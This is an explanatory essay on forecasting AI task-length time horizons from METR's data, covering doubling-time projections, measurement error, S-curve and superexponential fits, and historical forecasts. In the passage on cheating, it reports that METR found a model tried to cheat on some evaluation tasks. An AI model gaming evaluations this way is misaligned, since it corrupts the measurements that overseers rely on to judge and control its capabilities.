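A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 13.9 times Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours, or 3.8 doublings. The table uses METR's unrounded doubling times and starts from the model's release in early February 2026.

| Doubling time | Reaches 167 hours | Time horizon after one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 11 months (January 2027) | 209 hours | 19 million hours |
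| 131 days | 16 months (June 2027) | 83 hours | 191,000 hours |
| 196 days | 25 months (February 2028) | 43 hours | 7,500 hours |

The highest projection is about five times the lowest after one year and about 2,500 times the lowest after five years. At five years, the slowest trend gives tasks that would take one person nearly four years, and the fastest gives tasks that would take almost 10,000 years. Few tasks of that length exist that one person could attempt, so the largest number has no clear meaning as a measure of ability. The projected dates for reaching one-month tasks are easier to interpret, and they differ by only 14 months.

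### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

If METR's figure for Opus 4.6 is too high by a factor of k but the doubling time of T days is right, every projected date should be T × log₂ k days later. On METR's private tasks alone, the model's time horizon is 7 hours 11 minutes, which is 0.74 doublings below 12 hours. At 131 days per doubling, starting from the lower figure delays both the one-month and one-year horizons by about three months.

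An error in the slope, by contrast, shifts the projected dates further with each doubling. If the doubling time is 161 days (the top of METR's interval) instead of 131, the one-month horizon arrives almost four months later. A one-year horizon, at 2,004 hours, is 7.4 doublings away and arrives more than seven months later.

METR's researchers therefore worry less about the level. In a passage quoted by one of the paper's critics, they wrote that even if the absolute measurements were off by a factor of 10, the trend would still predict that in under a decade agents will be able to do software tasks that take days or weeks. A factor of 10 is 3.3 doublings, so an overestimate of that size would delay each date by 14 months at the 131-day pace and 21 months at the 196-day pace.

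Kinds of work can differ in how long their time horizons are and in how fast those horizons grow. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks, including maths contests, science questions and operating a computer through its screen. Time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning but grew at a similar rate, so METR described computer use as about two years behind. The time horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months, compared with about three months for one set of maths problems, and at those rates the gap widens every year. METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential, but it called the individual results noisy, and many of the benchmarks had no timed human attempts.

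### How forecast errors grow with distance

J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond worked out how large the errors in such projections should be in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016). They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. In each period it changes by a fixed average amount, the drift, plus a random shock with standard deviation K. A forecaster estimates the drift from m past changes and projects it τ periods ahead. In the simplest version, where the shocks are independent, the typical size of the forecast error is

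K × √(τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the root comes from future shocks, which partly cancel out. The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated drift, which doesn't cancel because the same error recurs in every period. Drift error becomes the larger source of uncertainty once τ exceeds m, that is, once the forecast extends further into the future than the data extend into the past.

Farmer and Lafond tested the approach on historical data for 66 technologies. They made forecasts from many past dates, using only the data available at each date. A version of the formula that allows for correlated shocks described the distribution of forecast errors well.

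For illustration, suppose that K in the formula, the quarter-to-quarter variation in time horizon growth, is half a doubling. Data since 2024 give eight quarterly changes, and data since 2019 give 28.

| Forecast distance | Typical error, 8 quarters of data | Typical error, 28 quarters of data |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 2.3x | 2.1x |
| Two years | 4x | 3x |
| Five years | 18x | 8x |

"Typical" here means one standard deviation, so about a third of outcomes would be further off in one direction or the other. The extra history hardly helps a one-year projection, but it cuts the error in a five-year projection by more than half.

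But the formula assumes that the drift never changes. If growth sped up in 2024, the older 20 quarters measure a pace that no longer applies, and including them makes the forecast worse. After five years, METR's fastest and slowest trends differ by a factor of 2,500, which is far larger than either error in the bottom row. Most of the uncertainty about 2031 therefore comes from not knowing which growth rate will apply, rather than from random variation around that rate.

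### Few long tasks

METR's January 2026 suite has 228 tasks, but only 31 take a human eight hours or more. METR had times from successful human attempts for just five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

*How to game the METR plot* (2025), a forum post by the pseudonymous shash42, makes a similar point about the older suite. For most of 2025, the leading models had time horizons of between one and four hours, a range that contained only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but on none of the six lasting two to four. The fitted curve therefore had to fall steeply between those two groups, and METR estimated the model's time horizon at 59 minutes. Many tasks in the one-to-four-hour range were cybersecurity contests or machine learning exercises, with published descriptions. A company that trained its models on similar problems could,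 intentionally or not, raise its score a lot.

By early 2026, the leading models were solving some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence of what they couldn't do. METR researcher Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6, then 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20 hours. METR's February 2026 progress report described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. Longer tasks are expensive to add. Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, and few experienced programmers could spare the weeks.

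METR's November update included longer tasks and some that need judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. A line fitted to tasks with checkable answers doesn't predict when models will do well at tasks that need judgement.

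Cheating also makes time horizon estimates less certain. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it tried to cheat on some tasks. Under METR's standard rule, which counts such attempts as failures, the time horizon was 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

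The first figure implies that the time horizon had not grown since Opus 4.6, and the last implies that it had doubled about every two months. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement, so it relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge the model's abilities. That is reasonable for a safety assessment, but the resulting judgment can't be used as evidence that the trend continued, because it is partly based on the trend.

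### Choices in the analysis

In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a note for METR, Alexander Barry examined how much the time horizon estimates depend on the statistical method. METR had just corrected a regularisation mistake that had made every model's success curve too shallow. The mistake tended to lower the 50% time horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which made the trend slightly too steep.

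Failing short tasks can raise a model's estimated time horizon when the estimate comes from a logistic curve. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models sometimes fail them. To accommodate those failures, the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve, which pushes the 50% point towards longer tasks. Barry changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its performance strictly better, but its estimated 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

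He then tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the results, from other S-shaped curves to a simple moving average. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent 50% time horizons by up to 35%, and some doubled the 80% horizons. The version that best predicted results left out of the fit used the same steepness for every model.

Excluding the public tasks lowered Opus 4.6's estimate by 40%, mainly because the model did very well on five long machine learning tasks that METR had published. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. Most other models' 50% estimates moved by no more than 5–10%.

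The human times are noisy too. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimated lengths within a factor of four. Very long estimates are therefore more likely to be too high than too low. He simulated adding more noise to the data, measured the effect, and extrapolated back to data with no noise. This lowered the estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. Excluding the public tasks as well lowered it to 5 hours 20 minutes. Barry warned against relying on these exact numbers, because the extrapolation is very uncertain.

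Most of these choices lower the estimates for the best recent models, though the lower estimates stay within METR's very wide confidence intervals. The difference between 12 hours and 5 hours 20 minutes is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the 131-day pace. If the estimates for earlier models are correct, part of the recent growth is an artefact, so the slope falls too.

### Errors that grow with task length

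METR and Witkin, one of its harshest critics, mainly disagree about whether errors in human times affect the slope. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects to how METR collected the human data. METR recruited participants mainly through its staff's professional contacts, used about three successful attempts per task, and paid by the hour, which could reward slowness despite bonuses for speed. METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the outside participants on problems from METR's own code.

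Overestimating every human time by the same factor wouldn't change the slope. But Witkin argues that the error probably grows with task length, because almost anyone takes about the same time on a very short task, while an expert may finish a long one much faster than a newcomer. If so, METR has overestimated the times for its longest tasks the most, and has therefore overstated growth. He adds that METR's confidence intervals don't account for this error, because the bootstrap treats the human times as exact.

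The original paper's co-author Thomas Kwa had addressed a similar concern in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), published by METR. He wrote that the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, so even an error correlated with length wouldn't change the doubling time much. A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings. If METR had overestimated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two and got the shortest right, the true growth would be 12.3 doublings, and the doubling time would be only 8% longer.

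This reply is strong for the series since 2019 but much weaker for the recent trend. From o1 to Opus 4.6, the time horizon doubled 4.2 times in 14 months, a doubling time of 102 days. Removing one of those doublings lengthens the doubling time to 135 days. Kwa acknowledged this weakness and credited his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that a systematic error in the long tasks could lead METR to misjudge the acceleration in 2025.

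He also wrote that he had no idea whether the true time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. But he still defended the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the projection that AI would reach a one-month time horizon in 2030.

### Whether the exponential comes from the method

shash42 also suspected that the exponential trend was built into METR's method, since a curve fitted to overall accuracy alone gave much the same result. In the comments, a METR employee replied by replacing the logistic curve with a deliberately crude straight-line fit. The uncertainty grew, but the trend remained exponential. Another commenter made no assumption about the curve's overall shape and also found a similar trend. shash42 accepted that the choice of curve probably didn't matter.

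The METR employee explained that task lengths in the suite are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, while models' raw scores have risen at a roughly steady rate. Each extra percentage point therefore multiplies the time horizon by a similar factor. Another commenter pointed out that this conversion makes the gaps between models look much larger. Opus 4.5 scored about 75%, GPT-5 about 70% and o3, an earlier OpenAI model, about 66%, which correspond to time horizons of 289, 138 and 94 minutes on the older suite. Growth is exponential in METR's units, but its significance depends on whether human time is a sensible scale for difficulty.

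Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this directly. They are statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, and used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's formula assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve f, shared by all the models:

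log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here t is the task's length in human time, α is the model's ability, and β is a constant. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. The data then determine the shape of f.

The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Between those two lengths, tasks that take humans longer are hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new method predicted held-out results better than METR's on every measure Nguyen and Fithian tried. It improved predictions mostly for models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the two methods gave nearly the same results for the strongest models.

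They don't dispute the exponential growth. When they rescaled their estimates of ability, α, to METR's units, the results were almost identical to METR's published time horizons. METR's line therefore seems to track a general ability score well, even where the conversion into minutes is poor.

No task in their data takes longer than 30 hours, and they see no reason why longer tasks should keep to the same relationship between human time and difficulty. Difficulty could level off again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, or rise more steeply. Projecting to 167 hours therefore requires assuming both that AI ability will keep growing at the same rate and that month-long tasks will be as much harder than day-long ones as the straight line implies.

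### Measuring AI against human success rates

Human participants also fail more often as tasks get longer. The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses this to define a different time horizon, the task length up to which a model succeeds more often than METR's human participants. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% time horizon over the same period.

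The new measure is unstable, however. Suppose the log-odds of success are a − b × log t for a model and aₕ − bₕ × log t for humans. The two lines cross at

log t = (a − aₕ) / (b − bₕ)

As the model's slope b approaches the human slope bₕ, the denominator approaches zero. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, had a slope of 0.58, compared with 0.38 for humans, and a crossing point of 440 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 had a slope of 0.40, much closer to the human slope, and a crossing point of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years.

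The post warns against taking this figure literally and recalculates it with a stronger human baseline. METR's human curve gives a 22% success rate on 16-hour tasks. If better-motivated people would succeed on half of those tasks, Opus 4.5's crossing point drops to 35.9 minutes, slightly below that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

METR has long played down its human success rates, because participants had little incentive to finish long tasks and often failed for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Those are good reasons not to forecast from the 1.9-month figure. But the post is right that a fixed 50% threshold doesn't mark human-level performance, so the date when the 50% time horizon reaches a month isn't the date when AI matches people on month-long tasks.

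### Forecasts and outcomes

By the summer of 2025, METR had published a long-run doubling time of about seven months and suggested that the doubling time since 2024 might have been closer to four. The table shows projections at both rates, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of about one hour in February 2025.

| Date | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
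| November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 4.7 hours | 2.7 hours (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) and 4.8 hours (Claude Opus 4.5), on the older suite |
| February 2026 | 3.1 hours | 7.1 hours | 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| September 2026 | 6.1 hours | 24 hours | about 40 hours (GPT-6 Astra), with longer tasks added |

Two models released in November 2025 fit different forecasts. METR called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max an on-trend improvement, and its time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes was close to the line for a seven-month doubling time. Opus 4.5 was almost exactly on the four-month line. A single model is weak evidence of which trend is right.

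By February, the forecast based on a seven-month doubling time was too low by a factor of about four. Measurement error could explain this gap only if the true value for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was near the top of its interval, which would raise the forecast to 5.4 hours, and the true value for Opus 4.6 was near the bottom of its interval, at 5 hours. By September, even the forecast based on a four-month doubling time was too low, if the second-hand figure of a working week for GPT-6 Astra is correct.

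Other forecasts based on the long-run trend also look too slow. In April 2026, Lee calculated that a doubling every six or seven months would bring week-long tasks in 2027 and month-long tasks in 2028. AI seems to have reached week-long tasks in September 2026. Kwa's projection of a one-month time horizon in 2030 already looks too late, since even the 196-day trend, restarted from Opus 4.6, reaches one month in February 2028. These comparisons use tasks like METR's, and Naam finds much slower growth on real research work at OpenAI.

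The fastest trend, by contrast, has projected too high. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon, the 89-day doubling time gives 62 hours for GPT-6 Astra's release in early September, about 50% more than the reported 40. The 131-day doubling time gives 37 hours, which is very close, and the 196-day one gives 25. The close match at 131 days depends on the starting point, however. If Opus 4.6's time horizon was really the 7 hours 11 minutes that METR measured on its private tasks, reaching 40 hours by September required a doubling every 85 days.

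## Telling exponential growth from an S-curve

Anyone who extends METR's trend line assumes that it won't bend before the date of the forecast. The usual alternative to an exponential is an S-curve, which looks exponential at first, slows after a midpoint and levels off at a ceiling. Total cases in an epidemic often follow one, because the disease eventually runs out of people to infect. Sceptics about AI forecasts often point out that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, but this only helps a forecaster who knows when the bend will come, and data from before the bend contain very little information about that.

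### The logistic curve

The standard S-curve is the logistic curve,

x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where K is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and r is the early growth rate. It describes a quantity whose growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling it has used up:

growth per unit of time = r × x × (1 − x/K)

While x is far below K, the bracket is close to one and growth is almost exponential. When x reaches half of K, the bracket is one half, so the percentage growth rate has fallen to half its early value. This is also the inflection point, where x gains the most per unit of time.

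Well before the midpoint, the exponential term in the first formula is much larger than the 1 beside it. Dropping the 1 gives

x(t) ≈ K × e^(r(t − t₀)) = (K × e^(−r × t₀)) × e^(rt)

Early data can determine r and the combined quantity in brackets, but not K and t₀ separately. If the ceiling is twice as high and the midpoint comes one doubling time later, the early curve is the same. Ceilings of 10 hours and 10,000 hours would therefore fit early time horizon data equally well. Their midpoints would be ten doublings apart, or about three and a half years at 131 days per doubling.

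Dividing the exponential by the S-curve it matches early on shows how slowly the two separate:

exponential / S-curve = 1 + e^(r(t − t₀)) = 1 / (1 − x/K)

| Share of ceiling reached | Early doubling times from the midpoint | Growth rate, compared with the early rate | Exponential divided by S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 before | 99% | 1.01 |
| 10% | 3.2 before | 90% | 1.11 |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 2 |
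| 75% | 1.6 after | 25% | 4 |
| 90% | 3.2 after | 10% | 10 |

At its inflection point, an S-curve is half as high as the exponential it first followed. The top of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 66 hours, is 5.5 times the central estimate of 12 hours. If growth had been levelling off and the old exponential implied 60 hours, the interval would still include the exponential. This one measurement could rule out the exponential only if the S-curve had reached 82% of its ceiling, which happens more than nine months after the inflection point if the exponential doubles every 131 days. Measurements of several models would show the bend sooner, but a line fitted to them would also tilt down slightly, making the bend look smaller.

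Better measurements would solve only part of the problem, as *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows. Three perfectly accurate values determine a logistic curve, but only because the formula assumes that growth starts slowing immediately and in proportion to x. The paper replaces the bracket 1 − x/K with the smaller of 1 and 2 − 2x/K, so that growth is exactly exponential up to half the ceiling and slows only after that. Before the halfway point, even unlimited perfect data would not reveal the ceiling. Fitting a logistic curve to such data will still give a definite ceiling, but it will come from the choice of formula.

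They also simulated an outbreak and refitted a logistic curve as the cases came in. Until the real inflection point arrived, the fitted curve kept placing it close to the date of the forecast. According to Sandberg and colleagues, forecasts based on S-curves typically place the slowdown soon after the forecast, and their estimates of the ceiling are very uncertain. For example, forecasters have repeatedly predicted an imminent peak in world oil production since the 1950s, while production kept rising.

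### Forecasting the peak of an epidemic

Epidemics ought to be easier to forecast than AI, because scientists understand how diseases spread and get new data every day. *Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) tried to forecast the peak of Spain's first COVID-19 wave using data from before the peak. In its model, people move in and out of confinement at home, and only those outside can catch the disease. If confinement is strict enough, active cases peak and then fall. If it isn't, cases keep growing exponentially, but more slowly.

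Castro and colleagues fitted the model to data up to 29 March 2020, two weeks into the national lockdown. It matched the past well, but the data were consistent with both a peak and continued growth. They estimated a 26% chance that the measures would produce a peak. With their median parameter values, cases doubled every 1.7 days before the lockdown and would eventually have doubled every 31 days. Cases peaked around 18 April. Spain had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, so the forecast may have been reasonable for the measures it covered.

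Castro and colleagues also generated artificial data from the model, with no errors or gaps, and fitted the model to only the growth phase. The predictions still varied widely, so errors in the data were not the main cause of the uncertainty. Adding more days of data didn't always narrow the range.

Cases grew more slowly after the lockdown in both scenarios, so the slowdown was not evidence that a peak was coming. Likewise, a longer doubling time in AI could be the start of a plateau or a change to slower exponential growth. A logistic curve can't represent the second possibility because it always has a ceiling.

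### A plateau fitted to METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that METR's data do not support exponential growth, even over short periods. They first circulated the argument in February 2026 and later presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in the position paper *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. METR had claimed that an S-curve fitted to its data would have an inflection point far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a logistic curve to 15 models' time horizons and found an inflection point in June 2025.

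A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so doubling its value there gives a rough estimate of the ceiling. On METR's older task suite, o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of 94 minutes, and GPT-5, released in August, had a time horizon of 138 minutes. If the fitted curve had its inflection point in June, about midway between those two values, its ceiling would be a little under four hours.

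In December 2025, METR had already estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same suite. On 20 February, it added Claude Opus 4.6, now estimated at 12 hours. Even the bottom of that model's interval, 5 hours, is above the implied ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts the paper at the top of a list of premature predictions of a plateau. The list also includes official solar power forecasts, which repeatedly showed growth in new installations stopping.

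The fit probably put the inflection point so early because it minimised squared errors in hours, whereas METR minimises squared errors in the logarithm of the time horizon. GPT-4 has a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5 has one of 214 minutes on the newer suite. A curve that overestimates GPT-4 by a factor of two is off by 3.5 minutes, while one that overestimates GPT-5 by 10% is off by 21.4 minutes. After squaring, the GPT-5 error counts about 37 times as much. The few newest models therefore determine most of the curve's shape. Castro and colleagues fitted their data on a logarithmic scale to avoid this problem.

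On a logarithmic scale, a logistic curve bends downwards from the start, and its doubling time is twice as long at the inflection point as it was early on. In METR's estimates, the doubling time is instead shorter for models released since 2023 than for the whole series since 2019. METR says it did not use a logistic curve because it saw no slowdown. It adds that when the data cover only the left side of the curve, small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling.

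Ge, Bastani and Bastani acknowledge some of these weaknesses. They tested their curves only on the data they fitted them to, and the curves have more adjustable parameters than METR's line, which makes a close fit easier to get. They also say that comparing errors in hours isn't fair to METR. The conference version still claims that the inflection point has passed.

Their second model treats AI capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the ability of the base model and one for reasoning, which arrived with o1. The fitted inflection point for base models is 21 November 2024, shortly after OpenAI released a preview of o1. For reasoning it is 6 June 2026. In this account, the rapid progress of 2025 came from reasoning, while base models were already levelling off.

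They also prove a theorem about the product of any number of S-curves with evenly and widely spaced midpoints. Early on, each of k curves is growing at rate r, so their product grows at rate k × r. When the first curve levels off, the rate falls to (k − 1) × r, and it keeps falling in steps until the last curve has levelled off. If the midpoints are D apart and the last one comes at time T, the product before T is roughly

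x(t) ≈ K × e^(−r(T − t)² / 2D)

On a logarithmic axis, this is the rising half of an upside-down parabola, which gets flatter all the way to the top. The slowdown follows from assuming that the list of S-curves is complete. Ge, Bastani and Bastani acknowledge that their model rules out new breakthroughs, and they leave others to judge whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is likely. They also call multiplying the two parts together a plausible assumption that still needs testing.

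This model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. GPT-6 Astra came out in September. If its reported time horizon of about 40 hours is right, the time horizon has doubled about every 121 days since Opus 4.6. That is somewhat slower than the previous year's 97 days, but it is not a plateau, and the difference is well within the uncertainty about Opus 4.6's time horizon. Two months is too short to establish the trend after July, but the simpler model's ceiling was clearly wrong.

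Ge, Bastani and Bastani write that they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, rather than to make a rigorous forecast of their own. The failure of their first curve illustrates the bias towards an early slowdown that Sandberg and colleagues found, but it doesn't show that exponential forecasts are robust.

### Comparing four curves on the same data

The forum post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes a fairer comparison. It fits METR's results on individual tasks, up to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, with a single Bayesian model, which combines the data with prior assumptions to produce a range of probable values. The Bayesian model estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each AI model together. It allows two tasks that take humans equally long to differ in difficulty for AI, whereas METR's method treats them as equally hard.

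The author then tried four shapes for how ability grows over time. One is a straight line, which means exponential growth in the time horizon because ability is on a logarithmic scale. The quadratic curve and the power law, as fitted, have doubling times that shrink. The last is an S-curve with a ceiling on ability.

| Growth in ability | Average forecast for a one-month time horizon | 95% range |
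|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 |
| S-curve | almost never | not given |

All four models fitted the data about equally well, with similar scores for predicting left-out results and similar accuracy in assigning probabilities to success and failure. Yet three of them reach a one-month time horizon before 2029 on average, and the fourth almost never reaches it. Choosing between them therefore requires something other than the fit, such as a view about what drives AI progress.

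The straight line has a doubling time of 4.3 months (range 3.7 to 5.1), almost the same as METR's 131 days. But its forecast date is much later than one that counts a month as 167 working hours, which suggests the author counts all of the month's hours, about 720.

In a reply, someone from METR suggested that the alternatives would fit worse if the data went back to 2019. When the author added the older models, the four scores moved even closer together, but the data now had a kink that none of the smooth curves captured well. The power law, which can bend either way, provided no evidence of growth slower than exponential. The post therefore suggests only that the data couldn't rule out a plateau soon after December 2025, not that one had begun by then.

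Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested curves by fitting them to the earlier part of a series and measuring how well they predicted the later part, mainly over the next six months. This is closer to real forecasting than checking the fit to data already used. On three of its four measures, including METR's time horizon, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. On the fourth, based on a set of machine learning puzzles, the best predictor was a single straight line. None of the eight candidates was an S-curve, so the test can't show how well one would have done.

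### Successive S-curves

If each method of improving AI eventually runs out, overall progress can still be exponential, provided new methods keep replacing old ones. Suppose a new S-curve begins every D months, and each has a ceiling m times as high as the one before. Moving forward by D months puts each curve where its predecessor was, at m times the height. The sum of all the curves therefore satisfies

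x(t + D) = m × x(t)

which is growth by the same factor in every period of length D, with ripples in between. The doubling time is D / log₂ m. If a new method arrives every 12 months and raises the ceiling eightfold, the total doubles every four months, even though every single method levels off. (Each new method must also grow faster than the total while it is catching up.)

Continued exponential growth then depends on how often new methods arrive and how much more each one adds than the last. If the next method takes 24 months instead of 12, the doubling time rises from four months to eight. If every new method adds the same amount as the last, m is 1 and the total grows only linearly. If the gains keep shrinking, the small S-curves add up to one large S-curve. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, describes large S-curves made up of a cascade of smaller ones.

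According to *Big and Small* (2010), from 1930 the energy of each type of particle accelerator grew exponentially until it reached a ceiling, and then a new type took over. Over 60 years, the highest energy available grew by a factor of ten billion, doubling about every 22 months. Someone who studied only one type would have correctly predicted its ceiling but badly underestimated the field's growth.

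The airspeed record shows how such a sequence can end. Astral Codex Ten describes three or four generations of aircraft engine, each of which improved until it reached its limits. The record stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h with the last generation, partly because nobody had a strong enough economic reason to develop another. It would have been hard to predict this from the earlier speed records alone.

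The move to reasoning models around the end of 2024 looks like the start of a new curve. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. This fits Ge, Bastani and Bastani's view that reasoning was a separate source of progress. But one transition isn't enough to estimate how often such transitions happen or to tell whether the next will be as large.

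Astral Codex Ten suggests a default for people who don't know what drives a trend. They should expect it to last about as long again as it has lasted already, a rule known as Lindy's law. If a trend has lasted A years, one version of the rule puts the chance that it lasts at least another s years at

A / (A + s)

Counting from 2019, the trend in AI had lasted seven years, so the chance that it would end within two years was 2/9, or 22%. But the answer depends heavily on the starting date. If a new trend began with the first reasoning model in September 2024, it had lasted only 20 months when the essay appeared in May 2026, and the same rule gives a 55% chance that it would end within two years. So anyone using the rule still has to decide whether reasoning models started a new curve.

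### Scores with a known ceiling

Many benchmarks report a score that can't exceed 100%, such as the percentage of tasks a model gets right, so growth in that score has to level off. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is a benchmark of interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. When it came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%. The foundation later reported scores of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in early September. That is about seven doublings in under six months, but another doubling would put the score above 100%.

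Here the ceiling K is 100%, so a forecaster doesn't have to estimate it. Rearranging the logistic formula gives

ln(x / (K − x)) = r(t − t₀)

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which are the ratio of the score to the gap between the score and its maximum. If the score follows a logistic curve, this logarithm rises in a straight line.

From March to July, the score grew 60-fold, and extending that exponential growth to early September gives an impossible 121%. The odds grew 86-fold over the same four months, and extending that growth gives a score of about 66%, close to the actual 62.7%. The match is partly luck, since any two points fit a line and the models came from different companies. The score also depends on the software around the model. In a second test on the same day, with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

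Exponential growth in the time horizon produces S-curves in benchmark scores. If the time horizon H in METR's success formula doubles at regular intervals and b stays the same, the chance of success on tasks of any fixed length L follows a logistic curve over time, with its midpoint when H reaches L. Scores on a benchmark of one-hour tasks would therefore level off even if the time horizon kept growing exponentially.

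Whether a chart shows a line, an exponential or an S-curve depends partly on the units. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues this by comparing the Epoch Capabilities Index with the time horizon.

Even a bend in the time horizon could come from the units it is measured in. If AI ability rose steadily, the time horizon would grow quickly through the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, then more slowly.

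## Growth that is faster than exponential

Growth can also bend upwards on a logarithmic chart. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, a projection with a fixed doubling time will be too low. Forecasters call this superexponential growth. The simplest formulas for it have the quantity becoming infinite on a date that can be calculated. No real quantity does that, so these formulas must fail before then, but they don't show when.

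### How all the doublings fit into a fixed time

Suppose the first doubling takes a time T, and each later one takes a fraction d less than the one before. If T is 4 months and d is 10%, the doublings take 4 months, 3.6 months, 3.24 months and so on. The first n doublings together take

T + T(1 − d) + T(1 − d)² + … + T(1 − d)^(n−1) = T × (1 − (1 − d)^n) / d

As n increases, (1 − d)^n approaches zero and the total time approaches T/d, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the quantity becomes infinite after 80 months when d is 5%, 40 months when d is 10%, and about 27 months when d is 15%.

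The table applies this to a time horizon that starts at 12 hours, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, and takes 4 months to double the first time.

| Each doubling is shorter by | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (exponential) | 96 hours | 768 hours | 6,100 hours |
| 5% | 108 hours | 1,500 hours | 39,000 hours |
| 10% | 125 hours | 5,000 hours | 45 million hours |
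| 15% | 154 hours | 221,000 hours | already infinite |

After one year, the highest value is only 1.6 times the lowest, a smaller gap than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for a single recent model. After two years, the highest is almost 300 times the lowest. A year of data would therefore hardly be enough to distinguish ordinary exponential growth from growth that becomes infinite 15 months later.

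### The continuous version

The same behaviour follows from a small change to the equation for exponential growth:

dx/dt = a × x^(1+e)

If e is zero, x grows exponentially at the rate a. If e is positive, the percentage growth rate is a × x^e, which rises as x rises. Dividing both sides by x^(1+e) and integrating gives

x(t) = x₀ × (1 − t/t*)^(−1/e), where t* = 1 / (e × a × x₀^e)

At time t* the bracket reaches zero and x becomes infinite. This happens for any positive e, though a smaller e gives a later date. Mathematicians call such growth hyperbolic.

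Each time x doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^e, so the doubling time shrinks by the fraction d = 1 − 2^(−e). As before, t* equals T/d. A d of 10% corresponds to an e of about 0.15.

Some superexponential curves never reach infinity at a finite date. If successive doublings take T, T/2, T/3, T/4 and so on, each is shorter than the last, but the total time they take grows without limit. A curve whose logarithm is quadratic in time also steepens forever but has a finite value on every date. Evidence that doubling times are shrinking is therefore not enough to show that a curve will reach infinity on some date.

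### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot forecast in the journal Science that the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

Biologists usually assumed that a population grows more slowly as it gets larger, because its members compete for food and space. That assumption produces an S-curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that humans are different because they can communicate. A larger population can cooperate better and develop technology that improves its living conditions, so they let the growth rate rise with population. They fitted the resulting equation to 24 published estimates of world population, going back to the time of Christ, and obtained

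N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

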